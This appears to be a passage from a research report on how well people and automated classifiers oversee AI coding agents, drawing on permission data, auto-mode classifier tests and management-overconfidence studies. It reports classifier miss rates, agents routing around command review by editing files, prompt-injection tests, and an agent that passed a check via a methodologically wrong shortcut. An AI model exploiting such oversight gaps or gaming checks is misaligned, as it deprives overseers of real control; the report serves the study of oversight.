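Settings are better evidence of weak oversight because they determine which actions a person never sees. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed interpreters such as Python, which can run almost anything. Also, 62% had used the mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions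 started in bypass mode.

These settings add to the problem of inattention. If actions were spread evenly over sessions, and people in the other 75% of sessions caught dangerous commands as often as the paid testers did, human approval would stop about 10% of dangerous commands (0.75 × 0.136 ≈ 0.10). The broad rules would lower that share further. A company whose policy requires approval for every command could be far from following it, even if no one decided to drop it.

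Choosing "Don't ask again" also turns one click into a lasting decision. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about permission requests. How closely people examined a request depended partly on how much they trusted the agent, how rushed they were and what the action could damage. Salerno and colleagues advise toolmakers not to treat repeated approvals as stable preferences, because people may be approving out of fatigue.

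### Whether experienced users supervise differently

Fewer approvals do not necessarily mean less oversight. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed millions of interactions and found that experienced users approve fewer actions manually but interrupt more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of Claude Code sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. New users interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns (the stretches of work between the agent starting and next stopping), compared with about 9% for experienced users.

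The researchers interpret this as a change of strategy. New users approve each step, so they have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, requiring a person to approve every action adds friction without necessarily improving safety. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is less generous, stressing that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions are fair, since a rise from 5% to 9% nearly doubles the interruption rate but still leaves 91% of turns uninterrupted.

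The strategy explanation is plausible, but other explanations also fit the data. Anthropic points out that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input, and that new users approve each action partly because the default settings require it. The experienced users were also unusually active. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have worked differently from the start.

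The most common reason for interrupting Claude was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Some users stopped it because they already had enough help (7%). In most of these cases people were steering the work, which is little evidence of whether anyone would catch a dangerous command. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, and a command that deletes a database can finish before anyone tries to stop it.

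Interrupting an agent is more useful when the damage can be undone. Only 0.8% of the actions Anthropic sampled from its public API, which other companies use to build agents on its models, appeared irreversible. Someone who notices a mistake in the rest a minute later may still be able to fix it.

The survey by Wu and colleagues gives some reason to doubt the strategy explanation. If developers who gave agents more autonomy were switching to another form of oversight, they should have used more safeguards or reviewed the remaining requests more closely. Instead, more autonomy was associated with approving more requests without close review in 48 of the 77 combinations of task and action tested, and with more safeguards in none of 110. But the survey didn't measure how often people interrupted, so both studies could be right.

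Anthropic's public API data show a similar pattern in other companies' agents. Some form of human involvement appeared in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Across all tasks, 73% of actions appeared to have a human in the loop. These figures are upper limits because Claude classified the actions and sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when they had none. They also include actions where a person was present but may not have examined what the agent did.

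### What a person needs in order to oversee an agent

Even an attentive reviewer can fail if the prompt doesn't show what matters. Passi and Singh, who observed a computational biology laboratory testing coding agents, set out four conditions for effective oversight. People need to know what the agent can do and how it tends to fail, and they need to see its intermediate steps as well as its results. They also need control, such as limits on its tools and data, and the ability to pause, redirect or reverse its work in time.

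An approval prompt mainly gives people a chance to intervene. According to Passi and Singh, the builders of the agents they observed favoured intervention and sometimes control, and neglected the other two conditions. One reason is that a confirmation button is easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done. OpenAI told users "you're always in control" when it announced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, because the agent asks permission before consequential actions and people can stop it at any time. These features let users intervene but don't ensure that they understand the agent's actions well enough to do so effectively.

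In one of the laboratory's tests, researchers asked an agent to compare the speeds of filmed fruit flies when a small light was on and when it was off. The accepted method is to calculate averages for each fly and then average across the group. The agent instead used one fly with plenty of data to represent them all. By chance, that fly moved at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The team discovered the shortcut only when it examined how the agent had reached the answer. The lead researcher called the answer "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

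A reviewer could miss this error without being complacent. A scientist who studied the output file for an hour would have found correct numbers and had good reason to approve them. More training or shorter shifts might help a reviewer who has stopped reading prompts, but the scientist would need to see the agent's method.

Seeing how agents reached an answer can take a lot of work. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The record ran to 7,230 words, about half an hour's reading. A company that keeps every such record can say that its agents' work is fully auditable, but it is unlikely to pay anyone to read more than a small sample.

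### Replacing human approval with an automated check

Companies that make coding agents have begun to abandon the approval prompt. When Gomes and McPeak announced an automated reviewer for the coding tool Cursor, they gave the same reason as Anthropic, that people stop reading prompts carefully after seeing enough of them. In October 2026 Anthropic said auto mode would become the default for individual and team subscribers in most of its Claude apps, beyond Claude Code.

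In auto mode's original design, as Anthropic describes it, the agent can search and read files, and edit files inside the project folder, without review. A classifier judges most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't sway it with a persuasive but wrong justification. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the decision goes back to a person.

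How much the classifier misses depends on the test.

| Test of auto mode | Source | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | Anthropic, August | 7% |
| Commands shown to the paid testers | Anthropic, August | 11% |
| 52 real actions that exceeded what the user wanted | Anthropic, earlier article | 17% |
| Deliberately ambiguous tasks | Ji and colleagues | 81% |

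The 17% comes from the most realistic cases, but there were only 52 of them, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For instance, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic wrote at the time that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for people who approve every action carefully. The August experiment suggests that few people are still that careful after the fiftieth prompt.

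Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, obtained the 81% in April from tasks where the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or the level of risk was not. Of 253 actions that changed something, 37% never reached the classifier because they were edits inside the project. Agents could often edit a file to achieve what they would otherwise have done with a command. Among the actions that reached it, the classifier missed 70% of the dangerous ones and blocked 32% of the safe ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's figure to the harder workload and don't see a contradiction. Anthropic has strengthened the classifier since April.

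Suppose a company says its approval process catches 95% of dangerous commands. On the August test, the control gap would be 81 percentage points with human approval and 6 with the classifier, so replacing the person with the classifier probably raises actual control a lot for plainly dangerous commands. On the ambiguous tasks, the classifier would leave a gap of 76 points, although people might do no better.

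Among Anthropic sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so some of the difference may come from the kind of work they did in each.

People can also trust the classifier too much. They tend to become complacent about automated systems that are usually right, and a user who no longer sees prompts has fewer reminders that something could go wrong. Good test results can add to this complacency. Anthropic commissioned a test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on its latest models with no permission checks succeeded only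 0.09% of the time on average. Most of the resistance therefore came from the models, and a security team that attributed it to the classifier would overestimate how much protection the classifier adds.

Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that automated review is better than constant prompts but notes that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. He would also like more independent confirmation of the prompt injection results. He doubts, for example, that any version of auto mode could stop a malicious software package whose instructions look like an ordinary step in running a project's tests. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

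Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. An automated filter could make these reviews more effective by removing most of the harmless requests. In the earlier example, 10 of 10,000 requests were dangerous. A classifier that flagged 83% of the dangerous requests and 0.4% of the safe ones, the rates in Anthropic's earlier article, would flag about 48 requests, about 8 of them dangerous. For a person who reviewed only those, about one request in six would be dangerous instead of one in a thousand, which might keep them alert.

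In one group in Yan's experiment, an automated reviewer allowed eight of the 18 actions and referred the other ten to the participants, including all seven that went beyond the user's request. Participants approved those seven 46% of the time.

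## Why managers rate their own control too highly

The people in Yan's experiment felt in control no matter how much they let through, but they were ordinary users, not managers. The best evidence on how managers judge themselves comes from finance, manufacturing and hospitals. None of it involves AI agents, so applying it to companies that run them is an inference, and some results carry over better than others.

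### Three kinds of overconfidence

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes three kinds of overconfidence. Overestimation is thinking you did better than you did, like a student who believes he got five quiz questions right when he got three. Overplacement is wrongly thinking you did better than other people. Overprecision is being too sure that your beliefs are accurate. To measure overprecision, researchers ask people for a range they are 90% sure contains a figure, such as the length of the Nile. These ranges contain the right answer less than half the time.

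| Form | A claim about agents | What would show that it is overconfident |
|---|---|---|
| Overestimation | "Our reviewers catch 90% of dangerous requests" | A seeded test in which they catch 40% |
| Overplacement | "We control our agents better than most banks do" | The same test at many banks, with this one in the lower half |
| Overprecision | "We are 90% sure that 2% to 4% of our agents are unregistered" | Many such ranges, of which far fewer than 90% contain the true figure |

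The control gap measures overestimation. A company can test for overestimation on its own, but it needs results from other companies to find out how it ranks. A single 90% range that misses the true figure proves little, since well-judged 90% ranges should miss one time in ten.

Surveys that ask managers how confident they are tend to mix overestimation with overprecision. Moore and Healy find the same problem in about 74% of studies of overestimation, because those studies ask people how sure they are that a particular answer is right. Suppose a security chief is 95% sure that her team can stop any agent within a minute, and it can't. She has overestimated the team and was too sure of her own judgement. Asking her how many of 20 test agents the team would stop in time would be more informative. If she said 12, with a possible range of 5 to 18, her estimate might still be too high, but the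 wide range would give her board a good reason to pay for a test.

### The illusion of control

People sometimes believe they influence events they can't affect. In *The Illusion of Control*, Langer (1975) defined this illusion as expecting a higher chance of success than the objective odds justify. She predicted that people would become too confident about a game of chance if it had features of a game of skill, such as competition, choice, familiarity or involvement.

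In Ellen Langer's best-known study, some people chose their own lottery ticket and others were given one. All the tickets had the same chance of winning, but people who had chosen theirs were more reluctant to sell or exchange it, as Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) recount. In another study, some people learned the three numbers on their ticket over several days, which was meant to involve them more, while others learned them all at once. When offered a ticket in a different lottery with obviously better odds, 64% of the first group kept the one they had, compared with 32% of the second.

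Approval prompts have several of these features. The reviewer makes a choice many times a day and gets to know the agent. This is true even if the choice has no effect, for instance because the reviewer can't understand the command or the agent can get the same result without approval. If Langer was right, these reviewers will feel more in control than they are, and a manager who sees them answering prompts may too.

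The lottery result may not be reliable, however. Kühberger, Perner and colleagues tried to replicate it in four experiments, and none succeeded. They also found no earlier replications of the lottery study, according to *the illusion of the illusion of control*, a 2015 post on a statistics blog. Even so, Klusowski and colleagues point out that Langer's paper has more than 5,000 citations and that many scholars accept its finding as fact. Someone may also refuse to sell a ticket for fear of regretting the sale, without believing that the ticket is more likely to win.

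*Trading on illusions* (Fenton-O'Creevy, Nicholson and colleagues, 2003) measured beliefs about control more directly, by testing 107 financial traders at four organizations, which Alpha Architect (2014) identifies as London investment banks. More than half managed other traders. They typed on a keyboard while a chart moved on the screen, then estimated how much their typing had influenced it. The typing had no effect. Some traders realized this, but others were convinced that they had full control, according to the finance website Daily Speculations. Traders with a stronger illusion of control had lower total pay and got lower performance ratings from their managers.

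The illusion may have made these traders slower to respond to bad news, or weaker traders may have been worse at interpreting any evidence, whether on the test chart or in the market. Either way, the traders who felt most in control were not the ones whose judgement their banks had most reason to trust. The study is weaker evidence on whether people in general overestimate their control, because the traders had no control in the test and so could not have underestimated it.

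### How executives judged the market and their own organizations

The largest study of overprecision among executives, *Managerial Miscalibration* by Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, used stock market forecasts. Every quarter from June 2001 to March 2011, US finance chiefs predicted the next year's return on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. They also gave a low figure that they thought the return had a one-in-ten chance of falling below, and a high figure that they thought it had a one-in-ten chance of exceeding. The actual return should have fallen between the two figures 80% of the time, but it did so in only 36.3% of more than 13,300 forecasts.

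That result is less certain than the number of forecasts suggests. Everyone who answered in the same quarter was predicting the same return, so there were only 40 outcomes, which overlapped and included the 2008 crash. But even in the calmest quarters, only 59% of returns fell inside the ranges. The ranges were also far too narrow by historical standards. They averaged 14.5 percentage points, while the middle 80% of past yearly returns spanned 42.2 points. Only 3.4% of the finance chiefs gave a range wider than that. Usually only 5% to 8% of those invited responded, so the sample may not be typical of finance chiefs.

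The problem continued after the crisis. Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues (2020), in *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, added later surveys and found that only 24% of returns after mid-2011 fell inside the finance chiefs' ranges. The finance chiefs were too sure of their forecasts rather than too optimistic, since they predicted an average return of about 5%, which matched the actual average. Ben-David and colleagues found that those who were too sure about the market were also too sure about their own firms' projects. By analogy, a manager might correctly expect agents to cause an average of one serious incident a year and still be unprepared for a year with four.

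Factory managers knew little about how well their own firms were run. *Management Practice & Productivity* (Bloom, Dorgan and colleagues, 2007) reports on interviews at more than 4,000 medium-sized manufacturers in Europe, Asia and the US. Interviewers questioned plant managers on 18 topics, including shop floor operations and the handling of talent, and scored the firm from one to five on each. The managers didn't know how the scoring worked, and the interviewers knew nothing about the firm's results. When a different interviewer spoke to another manager at the same firm, the scores were similar. Firms with higher scores were more productive and profitable and grew faster.

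At the end, the interviewers asked the managers to rate the overall management of their firm, leaving out their own performance to avoid false modesty. The ratings correlated poorly with both the interview scores and the firm's business results, in well-managed and badly managed firms alike.

A poor correlation shows that managers didn't know how good their firms were, but not that they rated them too highly, since it would also appear if half of them had been too harsh. The result is striking because each manager had just described to the interviewer the practices that earned the score. The managers had no standard to judge those practices by, and Bloom and colleagues suspect that most firms never compare their practices with accepted ones or even with those of competitors. The same could easily happen with AI agents. A manager may describe every step of an approval process accurately without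 knowing whether it catches 14% of dangerous commands or 60%.

Evidence from hospitals shows that board chairs tend to rate their own institutions too highly. Jha and Epstein (2010), in *Hospital governance and the quality of care*, surveyed the board chairs of US nonprofit hospitals. Their sample of 1,000 hospitals included extra ones from the best and worst 10% on measures of care for heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia (HealthLeaders Media, *Half of Nonprofit Hospital Boards Don't Value Clinical Quality as Top Concern*, 2009). Of the 722 chairs who replied, fewer than 1% rated their hospital's performance as worse than a typical hospital's (Olson, *Welcome to Lake Wobegon!*, 2009). More than half of the chairs of low-quality hospitals thought their hospital was above average (The Incidental Economist, *Quality in the board room—not just the operating room—can save lives*, 2015).

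Many of these chairs had little basis for their ratings. Only about a third had formal training in measures of clinical quality, yet three quarters said their boards had moderate or substantial expertise in clinical quality. Even at low-performing hospitals, 66% said so. Finances were on the agenda of every board meeting at 93% of hospitals, but quality of care was on every agenda at only 63%.

Surveys in two other countries gave similar results. In England, 132 of 171 board chairs responded to a survey by Jha and others, and they also greatly overestimated the quality of their hospitals. In the Australian state of Victoria, virtually all respondents to a 2012 survey of hospital boards rated their service's safety and quality as good as or better than the typical service's. Nearly all services can be at least typical if most perform about equally well, so Duckett's *What information should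 a hospital board receive about hospital quality?* goes too far in calling this result a mathematical impossibility. Similar performance doesn't explain the US results, because that survey included extra hospitals from the bottom 10%.

Board chairs are probably the closest match to executives who vouch for AI agents. Both answer for work they rarely see and depend on reports from the people below them. The finance chiefs' forecasts are a looser match, because nobody expects a finance chief to control the stock market.

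Companies may also be more likely to put overconfident people in charge. Ben-David and colleagues cite a theory that overconfident managers take large risks and end up either at the top or out of a job, while others stay in the middle ranks. IZA, a labour economics institute, summarizes an experiment that randomly assigned people to manage teams. Those who were eager to lead did worse than those appointed at random, and they tended to overestimate their abilities, especially their social skills. If firms let whoever most wants the job oversee AI agents, they may also end up with managers who perform worse and overestimate their abilities.

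### Why experience does not correct the belief

Finance chiefs get excellent feedback on their market forecasts, because the result arrives on a known date and nobody can dispute it. Boutros and colleagues studied more than 4,000 cases in which the same person made a forecast, saw the result and forecast again. When the return fell outside the forecast range, finance chiefs widened the next range from 12.3 percentage points by only about 2 points on average. They needed a range of about 40 points to match the historical spread.

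They also learned less from each miss, adding 3 points to their range after the first and nothing by the ninth. If the increase shrank steadily over those nine misses, a range of 12.3 points would grow to only about 26. Those whose ranges were worst at the start widened them by 3.2% after a miss, compared with 23.7% for those whose ranges were best. Boutros and colleagues explain this with a model in which people learn from evidence, but someone who starts out very sure gives each new result little weight.

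Managers can also misremember the feedback they get. Huffman, Raymond and Shvets (2022), in *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory*, studied managers who competed repeatedly for rewards and learned each time how they had done relative to others. The managers still made overconfident predictions, and they remembered their past results as better than they were. The same managers tended to make both errors. The Conversation's *Why are investors so cocky?* describes a similar pattern among stock investors. A log of an agent's failures would help if whoever answers the next questionnaire reads it first.

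Managers are likely to get much worse feedback about AI agents than a published market return provides. An agent may leak a file months before anyone notices. If it works under an employee's login, its actions may be logged as the employee's. When reviewers approve a dangerous command that happens to do no damage, they may never learn that they made a mistake. A manager therefore can't tell whether the controls worked that year or failed without consequences.

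A year with no known harm from an AI agent is weak evidence that a company's controls work. Suppose an agent attempts a seriously harmful action once every five years on average, and the company notices half of the harm that gets through and traces it to the agent. With controls that stop 90% of such actions, the chance of a year with no known harm is 99%. With controls that stop only 20%, it is still 92%. A manager who initially thinks the good and bad controls are equally likely should, after one such year, put the chance of having the good ones at 52%. Ten such years in a row should raise it to only 67%.

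A manager who concludes after one quiet year that the controls work is therefore relying on far too little evidence. Many managers could make this mistake, since most organizations in the two surveys that asked about material or measurable harm reported none. But minor incidents and near misses are common, so most managers do get some warnings. If the agent in the example attempted two harmful actions a year instead of one every five years, one quiet year would be as informative as ten quiet years at the original rate.

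Rarity doesn't always make people complacent. Moore and Healy cite studies in which people overestimated small risks, such as being injured in a terrorist attack or dying within the next year. Those people were answering questions about a specific danger, whereas a manager who has never seen an agent delete a database may not think of that danger at all.

### When a high rating is reasonable

People can rate themselves above average without making any mistake in reasoning. The economists Benoît and Dubra developed this objection to the research on overplacement. To use invented numbers, suppose half of all companies control their agents well and have a 10% chance of a known incident each year, while the other half control them poorly and have a 50% chance. Over the year, 70% of companies will have no known incident, and each of these can correctly work out that it has a 64% chance of being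 in the better half (0.45 ÷ 0.70). So 70% of companies, including half of the poorly controlled ones, will say that they are probably better than most.

So a survey in which most companies rank themselves above the median doesn't by itself prove overconfidence. It would be better to ask each company how likely it is to be in the better half. In the example, the companies with an incident would answer 17%, and the average across all companies would be exactly 50%. An average well above 50% would be a sign of real overplacement.

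The objection weakens the hospital evidence but doesn't refute it. Chairs of poor hospitals could reasonably have thought their hospitals were above average if most of the information that reached them was favorable. But if almost every chair had grounds for thinking their hospital was at least typical, those grounds must have been very weak, because the chairs of nearly all the bad hospitals had them too. A patient choosing a hospital would learn almost nothing from its chair's opinion, however reasonable. The objection also doesn't explain the finance chiefs' ranges, since well-judged 80% ranges should contain the result about 80% of the time in the long run.

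Moore and Healy raise a different problem: people often underestimate themselves. They gave 82 students 18 quizzes of ten questions each, and based part of the students' pay on how accurately they guessed their own scores.

| Quiz | Average score | Average score students thought they had | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | +0.01 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | +0.79 |

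Their explanation is that people have imperfect information about how they did, so they sensibly settle on a figure between what they expected beforehand and what their impression tells them:

estimate = w × prior expectation + (1 − w) × impression

Here w is a weight between 0 and 1 that is larger when the impression is less reliable. Suppose two managers each expect their reviewers to catch 80% of dangerous requests, and each gives that expectation the same weight as an impression that happens to be accurate. If the first manager's reviewers catch 40%, she will estimate 60%, which is 20 points too high. If the second manager's reviewers catch 96%, he will estimate 88%, which is 8 points too low.

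On this account, control gaps should be largest where control is weakest, and negative at the best-run companies. If managers' expectations were right on average, the errors would cancel out across many companies. The average gap would be positive only if managers expected too much control to begin with, as they might if they relied on a supplier's sales material. But the theory assumes people's impressions are accurate on average, which is doubtful for agents. Managers mostly hear about failures somebody noticed, so their impressions will be too favourable unless they allow for unnoticed failures.

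The theory also predicts that people who overestimate their own score on a hard task will believe they did worse than others. They know even less about others than about themselves, so they overestimate everyone else's score by more. In *Overconfidence*, Collins describes such a reversal in market-entry experiments, where people ranked themselves too high in easy markets and too low in hard ones. If overseeing agents is hard, the theory predicts that managers will overrate their control but believe they lag behind their competitors. The chairs of low-quality hospitals didn't fit this pattern, perhaps because they knew too little about their own hospitals to realize how badly things were going.

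Moore and Healy cite experiments on control that show a similar reversal, in which people who had a lot of control over an outcome tended to underestimate it. Something like this can happen to whole organizations. Burda, a health care columnist, describes a study in which executives at two health systems underrated their systems' performance. These executives reported large differences across their sites and wanted to standardize how the sites worked. They may have judged harshly because they knew where the faults were. A company that regularly slips dangerous requests into its approval queue as a test will also know about many failures that an untested company never sees, so its managers may feel less in control even though they have more control.

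## How warnings get lost between staff and executives

Executives who vouch for AI agents mostly rely on what other people tell them. In factories and hospitals, staff often see more problems than executives do, and much of what staff see never reaches the executives. Researchers have studied this mainly by measuring safety climate, which is members' shared perception of how much safety matters in their organization. They didn't design their questionnaires for AI agents, but a company could easily adapt them.

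### What a safety climate survey asks

Zohar and Luria (2005), in *A Multilevel Model of Safety Climate*, surveyed 3,952 production workers at 36 factories. The workers rated 32 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 5 (completely agree). Sixteen were about top management, such as whether it reacts quickly when told about safety hazards. The other 16 were about the workers' direct superior, such as whether he or she often talks about safety during the week. A group's climate score is the average of its workers' ratings.

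Workers judge how much safety matters by what managers do when it conflicts with speed, which may differ from what managers announce. If a supervisor lets a team skip safety procedures whenever production falls behind, the team learns that speed comes first, regardless of company policy. Workers behaved more safely in factories where top management scored better on safety, but the scores for direct superiors accounted for that relationship. An executive who knows the company's policy can therefore still be wrong about what its teams do.

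An average means little if the members of a group disagree. Researchers often measure agreement on a statement with this index:

agreement = 1 − (variance of the group's ratings ÷ variance expected if people answered at random)

On a five-point scale, random answers have a variance of 2. If half a team gives a statement a 2 and the other half gives it a 4, the average is 3 and the variance is 1, half that of random answers, so the agreement is 0.5. If everyone answers 3, the average is the same but the agreement is 1. Researchers usually want agreement of at least 0.70 before they treat an average as a shared view, and the typical factory and work group in Zohar and Luria's study were well above that. If a company averaged its executives' answers with its engineers', the result could describe a climate that neither group perceives.

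Zohar and Luria also checked the scores against independent evidence. A safety inspector audited each factory, and observers visited each work group seven times at random and recorded what share of the behaviour they saw was safe. The scores for top management correlated with the audits at 0.46, and those for direct superiors correlated with safe behaviour at 0.38. With only 36 factories, the first correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.15 to 0.7. Still, this is a better test than the self-reported surveys of AI executives.

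### How perceptions differ by rank

*Patient Safety Climate in US hospitals* (Singer, Falwell and colleagues, 2008) compares the answers of senior managers and front-line staff in a survey of 18,361 people at 92 hospitals. It reports the share of answers that were "problematic", meaning that they pointed to a poor safety climate. The figures below come from *Perception of patient safety climate in hospitals varies by management level*, a summary by the US government's Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ).

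| Problematic answers | Senior managers | Front-line staff |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 12.4% | 17.6% |
| Fear of blame or punishment for a mistake | 18.8% | 33.8% |
| Safety norms in the unit | 5.5% | 10.3% |
| All questions, nurses only | 11.5% | 19.1% |
| All questions, physicians only | 16.1% | 17.0% |

Singer and colleagues put the overall difference at 4.8 percentage points, less than the 5.2 in the table, probably because they adjusted for other differences. Supervisors fell in between, 3.1 points above senior managers.

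About 30% of respondents had come across unsafe care, and AHRQ notes that this share varied little by rank. Fear of blame varied much more. Part of that difference may reflect real risk, because a senior manager may have less to fear from a mistake than a nurse does. But managers who feel safe admitting mistakes may wrongly assume that everyone else does too.

Rank made little difference to physicians' views. Most physicians who become managers continue to treat patients, while nurses usually stop when they are promoted, and the researchers suggest that this explains the difference between the two professions. If they are right, managers' views differ from their staff's more because of distance from the work than because of seniority.

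The hospitals with the widest differences between ranks also tended to have the worst safety climates. This could mean that poor communication makes hospitals less safe, but arithmetic alone might also produce the pattern. Suppose that 12% of senior managers' answers are problematic at every hospital. The difference would be 2 percentage points where the front-line figure is 14%, and 13 points where it is 25%. The worst hospital would have the widest difference even though its managers were no less perceptive than managers elsewhere. Managers' answers would also give no indication of which hospitals had better safety climates.

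Quach, Kazis and colleagues (2019), in *Safety Climate in Nursing Homes*, found a similar pattern at 56 nursing homes run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Senior managers rated both how co-workers dealt with one another on safety and the home as a whole more favourably than nurses, nursing assistants and clinicians did. The differences were small to moderate, at a third to a half of a standard deviation.

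Results from China are less uniform. *Survey on patient safety climate in public hospitals in China* (Zhou, Bundorf and colleagues, 2015) covered 1,272 employees at six hospitals in Shanghai. Managers were more positive overall, but on three of the 12 scales they gave more problematic answers than doctors and nurses.

| Problematic answers | Managers | Physicians | Nurses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether mistakes lead to improvements | 16.6% | 11.1% | 11.0% |
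| Whether staff can speak up | 11.4% | 7.0% | 6.5% |
| Unsafe care seen or given | 42.5% | 40.3% | 38.7% |

Only 47 of the respondents were managers, so a few people could have produced these differences. When Zhou and colleagues compared average scores and adjusted for sex, education, experience and hospital, managers were more favourable than other staff about speaking up. The two groups did not differ reliably on the other two scales. The Shanghai results don't overturn the usual pattern, but they show that a company shouldn't assume its managers are more optimistic than other staff on every question.

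### Whose view matches what happens to patients

If front-line staff rate safety lower than senior managers do, that doesn't show who is right, because the staff could be too pessimistic. In *Relationship of safety climate and safety performance in hospitals*, Singer, Lin and colleagues (2009) compared survey answers from 91 hospitals with Medicare records of patient safety indicators. These are events that can harm patients, such as bed sores, bleeding after surgery and infections caught in hospital (AHRQ, *Hospitals with better safety climates have fewer events*). Patients had a lower risk of these events in hospitals where front-line staff perceived a better safety climate, but senior managers' perceptions did not predict the risk.

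*Perceptions of Hospital Safety Climate and Incidence of Readmission* (Hansen, Williams and Singer, 2011) made a similar comparison at 67 hospitals, using the share of patients readmitted within 30 days. The table gives the rise in that share, in percentage points, for each extra percentage point of problematic answers. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Patients treated for | Front-line staff's answers | Senior managers' answers |
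|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 0.13 (0.03 to 0.22) | 0.01 (−0.05 to 0.08) |
| Heart failure | 0.16 (0.04 to 0.29) | 0.06 (−0.01 to 0.14) |

If the share of problematic answers from front-line staff were 10 percentage points higher at one hospital than at another, the share of its heart attack patients who return would be about 1.3 points higher, compared with an average of about 20%. The same difference among senior managers would correspond to an increase of only 0.1 points.

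This evidence is only suggestive. The front-line figures differ reliably from zero and the managers' figures don't, but that doesn't show that the two differ from each other. If the estimates were independent, the difference would fall just short of statistical significance for heart attacks and well short for heart failure. Some hospitals also had as few as six senior managers in the survey. An average of so few responses is noisy, which weakens a correlation even if each manager is as perceptive as each nurse.

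The managers' views on three topics, including how quickly the hospital dealt with problems, did predict readmissions for heart failure. What front-line staff knew also depended on their jobs. Nurses' answers tracked readmissions for heart failure, where patients need a lot of instruction before they go home. Physicians' answers tracked readmissions for heart attacks, where more depends on the treatment. Similarly, engineers may know most about an AI agent's permissions and daily users most about its mistakes, so a survey should include both.

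### Where warnings drop out

A report of an agent's mistake has to pass through several people before it reaches an executive. Suppose a company's agents make 200 serious mistakes in a quarter. Staff notice 100 of them and report 40. Supervisors pass on 30, and the executives' dashboard counts only the three that cost money. An executive who reads the dashboard carefully will know of 1.5% of the mistakes, even if nobody has lied.

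Warnings first get lost when staff don't notice a problem. Most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a clearly dangerous command, and someone who doesn't see the danger has nothing to report. Some mistakes look like correct work, as the fruit fly analysis did until the laboratory examined the agent's method.

People may also notice a problem and say nothing, which organizational researchers call employee silence. In the Shanghai hospitals, 40% of respondents thought people would keep quiet about a mistake with significant consequences if nobody else had noticed it. About three quarters expected people to be disciplined if their mistakes were discovered. Zhou, Bai and colleagues (2018) later surveyed 4,121 people at 54 hospitals for *Patient safety climate in general public hospitals in China*, and 65% of the answers about fear of blame and punishment were problematic. Fear was much less common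 in the US hospitals, but even there about a third of front-line staff reported it.

Liukka, Hupli and Turunen (2021), in *Differences between professionals' views on patient safety culture*, studied reporting at a Finnish health care organization where staff could file reports anonymously. Even so, 47% of the physicians surveyed had filed none in the past year, though only about 19 took part. Physicians filed 1% of all reports across the organization. Of 1,068 reported accidents, such as falls, only 12 came from acute care. The long-term wards and nursing homes had about three times as many beds, and their patients are probably more likely to fall, but they reported almost 90 times as many accidents, which suggests that many accidents in acute care went unreported.

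Besides fear, the barriers to reporting that Liukka and colleagues list from earlier studies include a lack of feedback and the belief that a report won't help the patient. At the Finnish organization, managers rated feedback and communication about errors an average of 4.12 on a five-point scale, while practical nurses rated it 3.18. All of the managers' answers about openness of communication were positive. Managers who believe that staff speak freely will tend to take a low number of reports as good news.

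Supervisors can delay the reports that staff do file. At the Finnish organization, 7% of the year's reports were still waiting for a manager to deal with them. Supervisors may also have a personal reason to play a problem down. In Shanghai, 59% of respondents said that when pressure builds, their unit's management wants them to work faster, even if it means taking shortcuts that could harm patients. A supervisor who has told staff to clear a backlog of agents' requests may be reluctant to report that someone approved a bad one in the rush.

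Finally, a dashboard reduces many reports to a few numbers. In the 54 Chinese hospitals, only 9% of all answers were problematic, and only 3% of those about senior managers' engagement with safety. An executive who saw just those two figures would think the hospitals had little to worry about. They would not see the 65% for fear of blame, because it is averaged with the other results, yet it is the best reason to doubt that the hospitals hear about their own mistakes.

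Reported incidents can also rise when control improves. If staff in the earlier example became twice as likely to report mistakes, and nothing else changed, the dashboard would show six costly mistakes instead of three. An executive might conclude that the agents had become more dangerous. Comparing the reports with an independent count, such as a search of the logs for one kind of mistake, would show whether the agents were making more mistakes or staff were reporting more of them.

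### What the surveys can't establish

Safety climate and accidents may be related because a poor climate causes accidents, because accidents make staff think less of the climate, or because something else, such as a shortage of nurses, causes both. Hansen and colleagues used climate answers from a year before the readmissions they analysed, which makes it less likely that those readmissions shaped the answers. But a hospital with many readmissions in one year probably had many the year before, and those could still have shaped the answers. *Enhancing hospital safety*, a more recent study, found a strong link between climate and safety performance but still calls for more research to establish causality.

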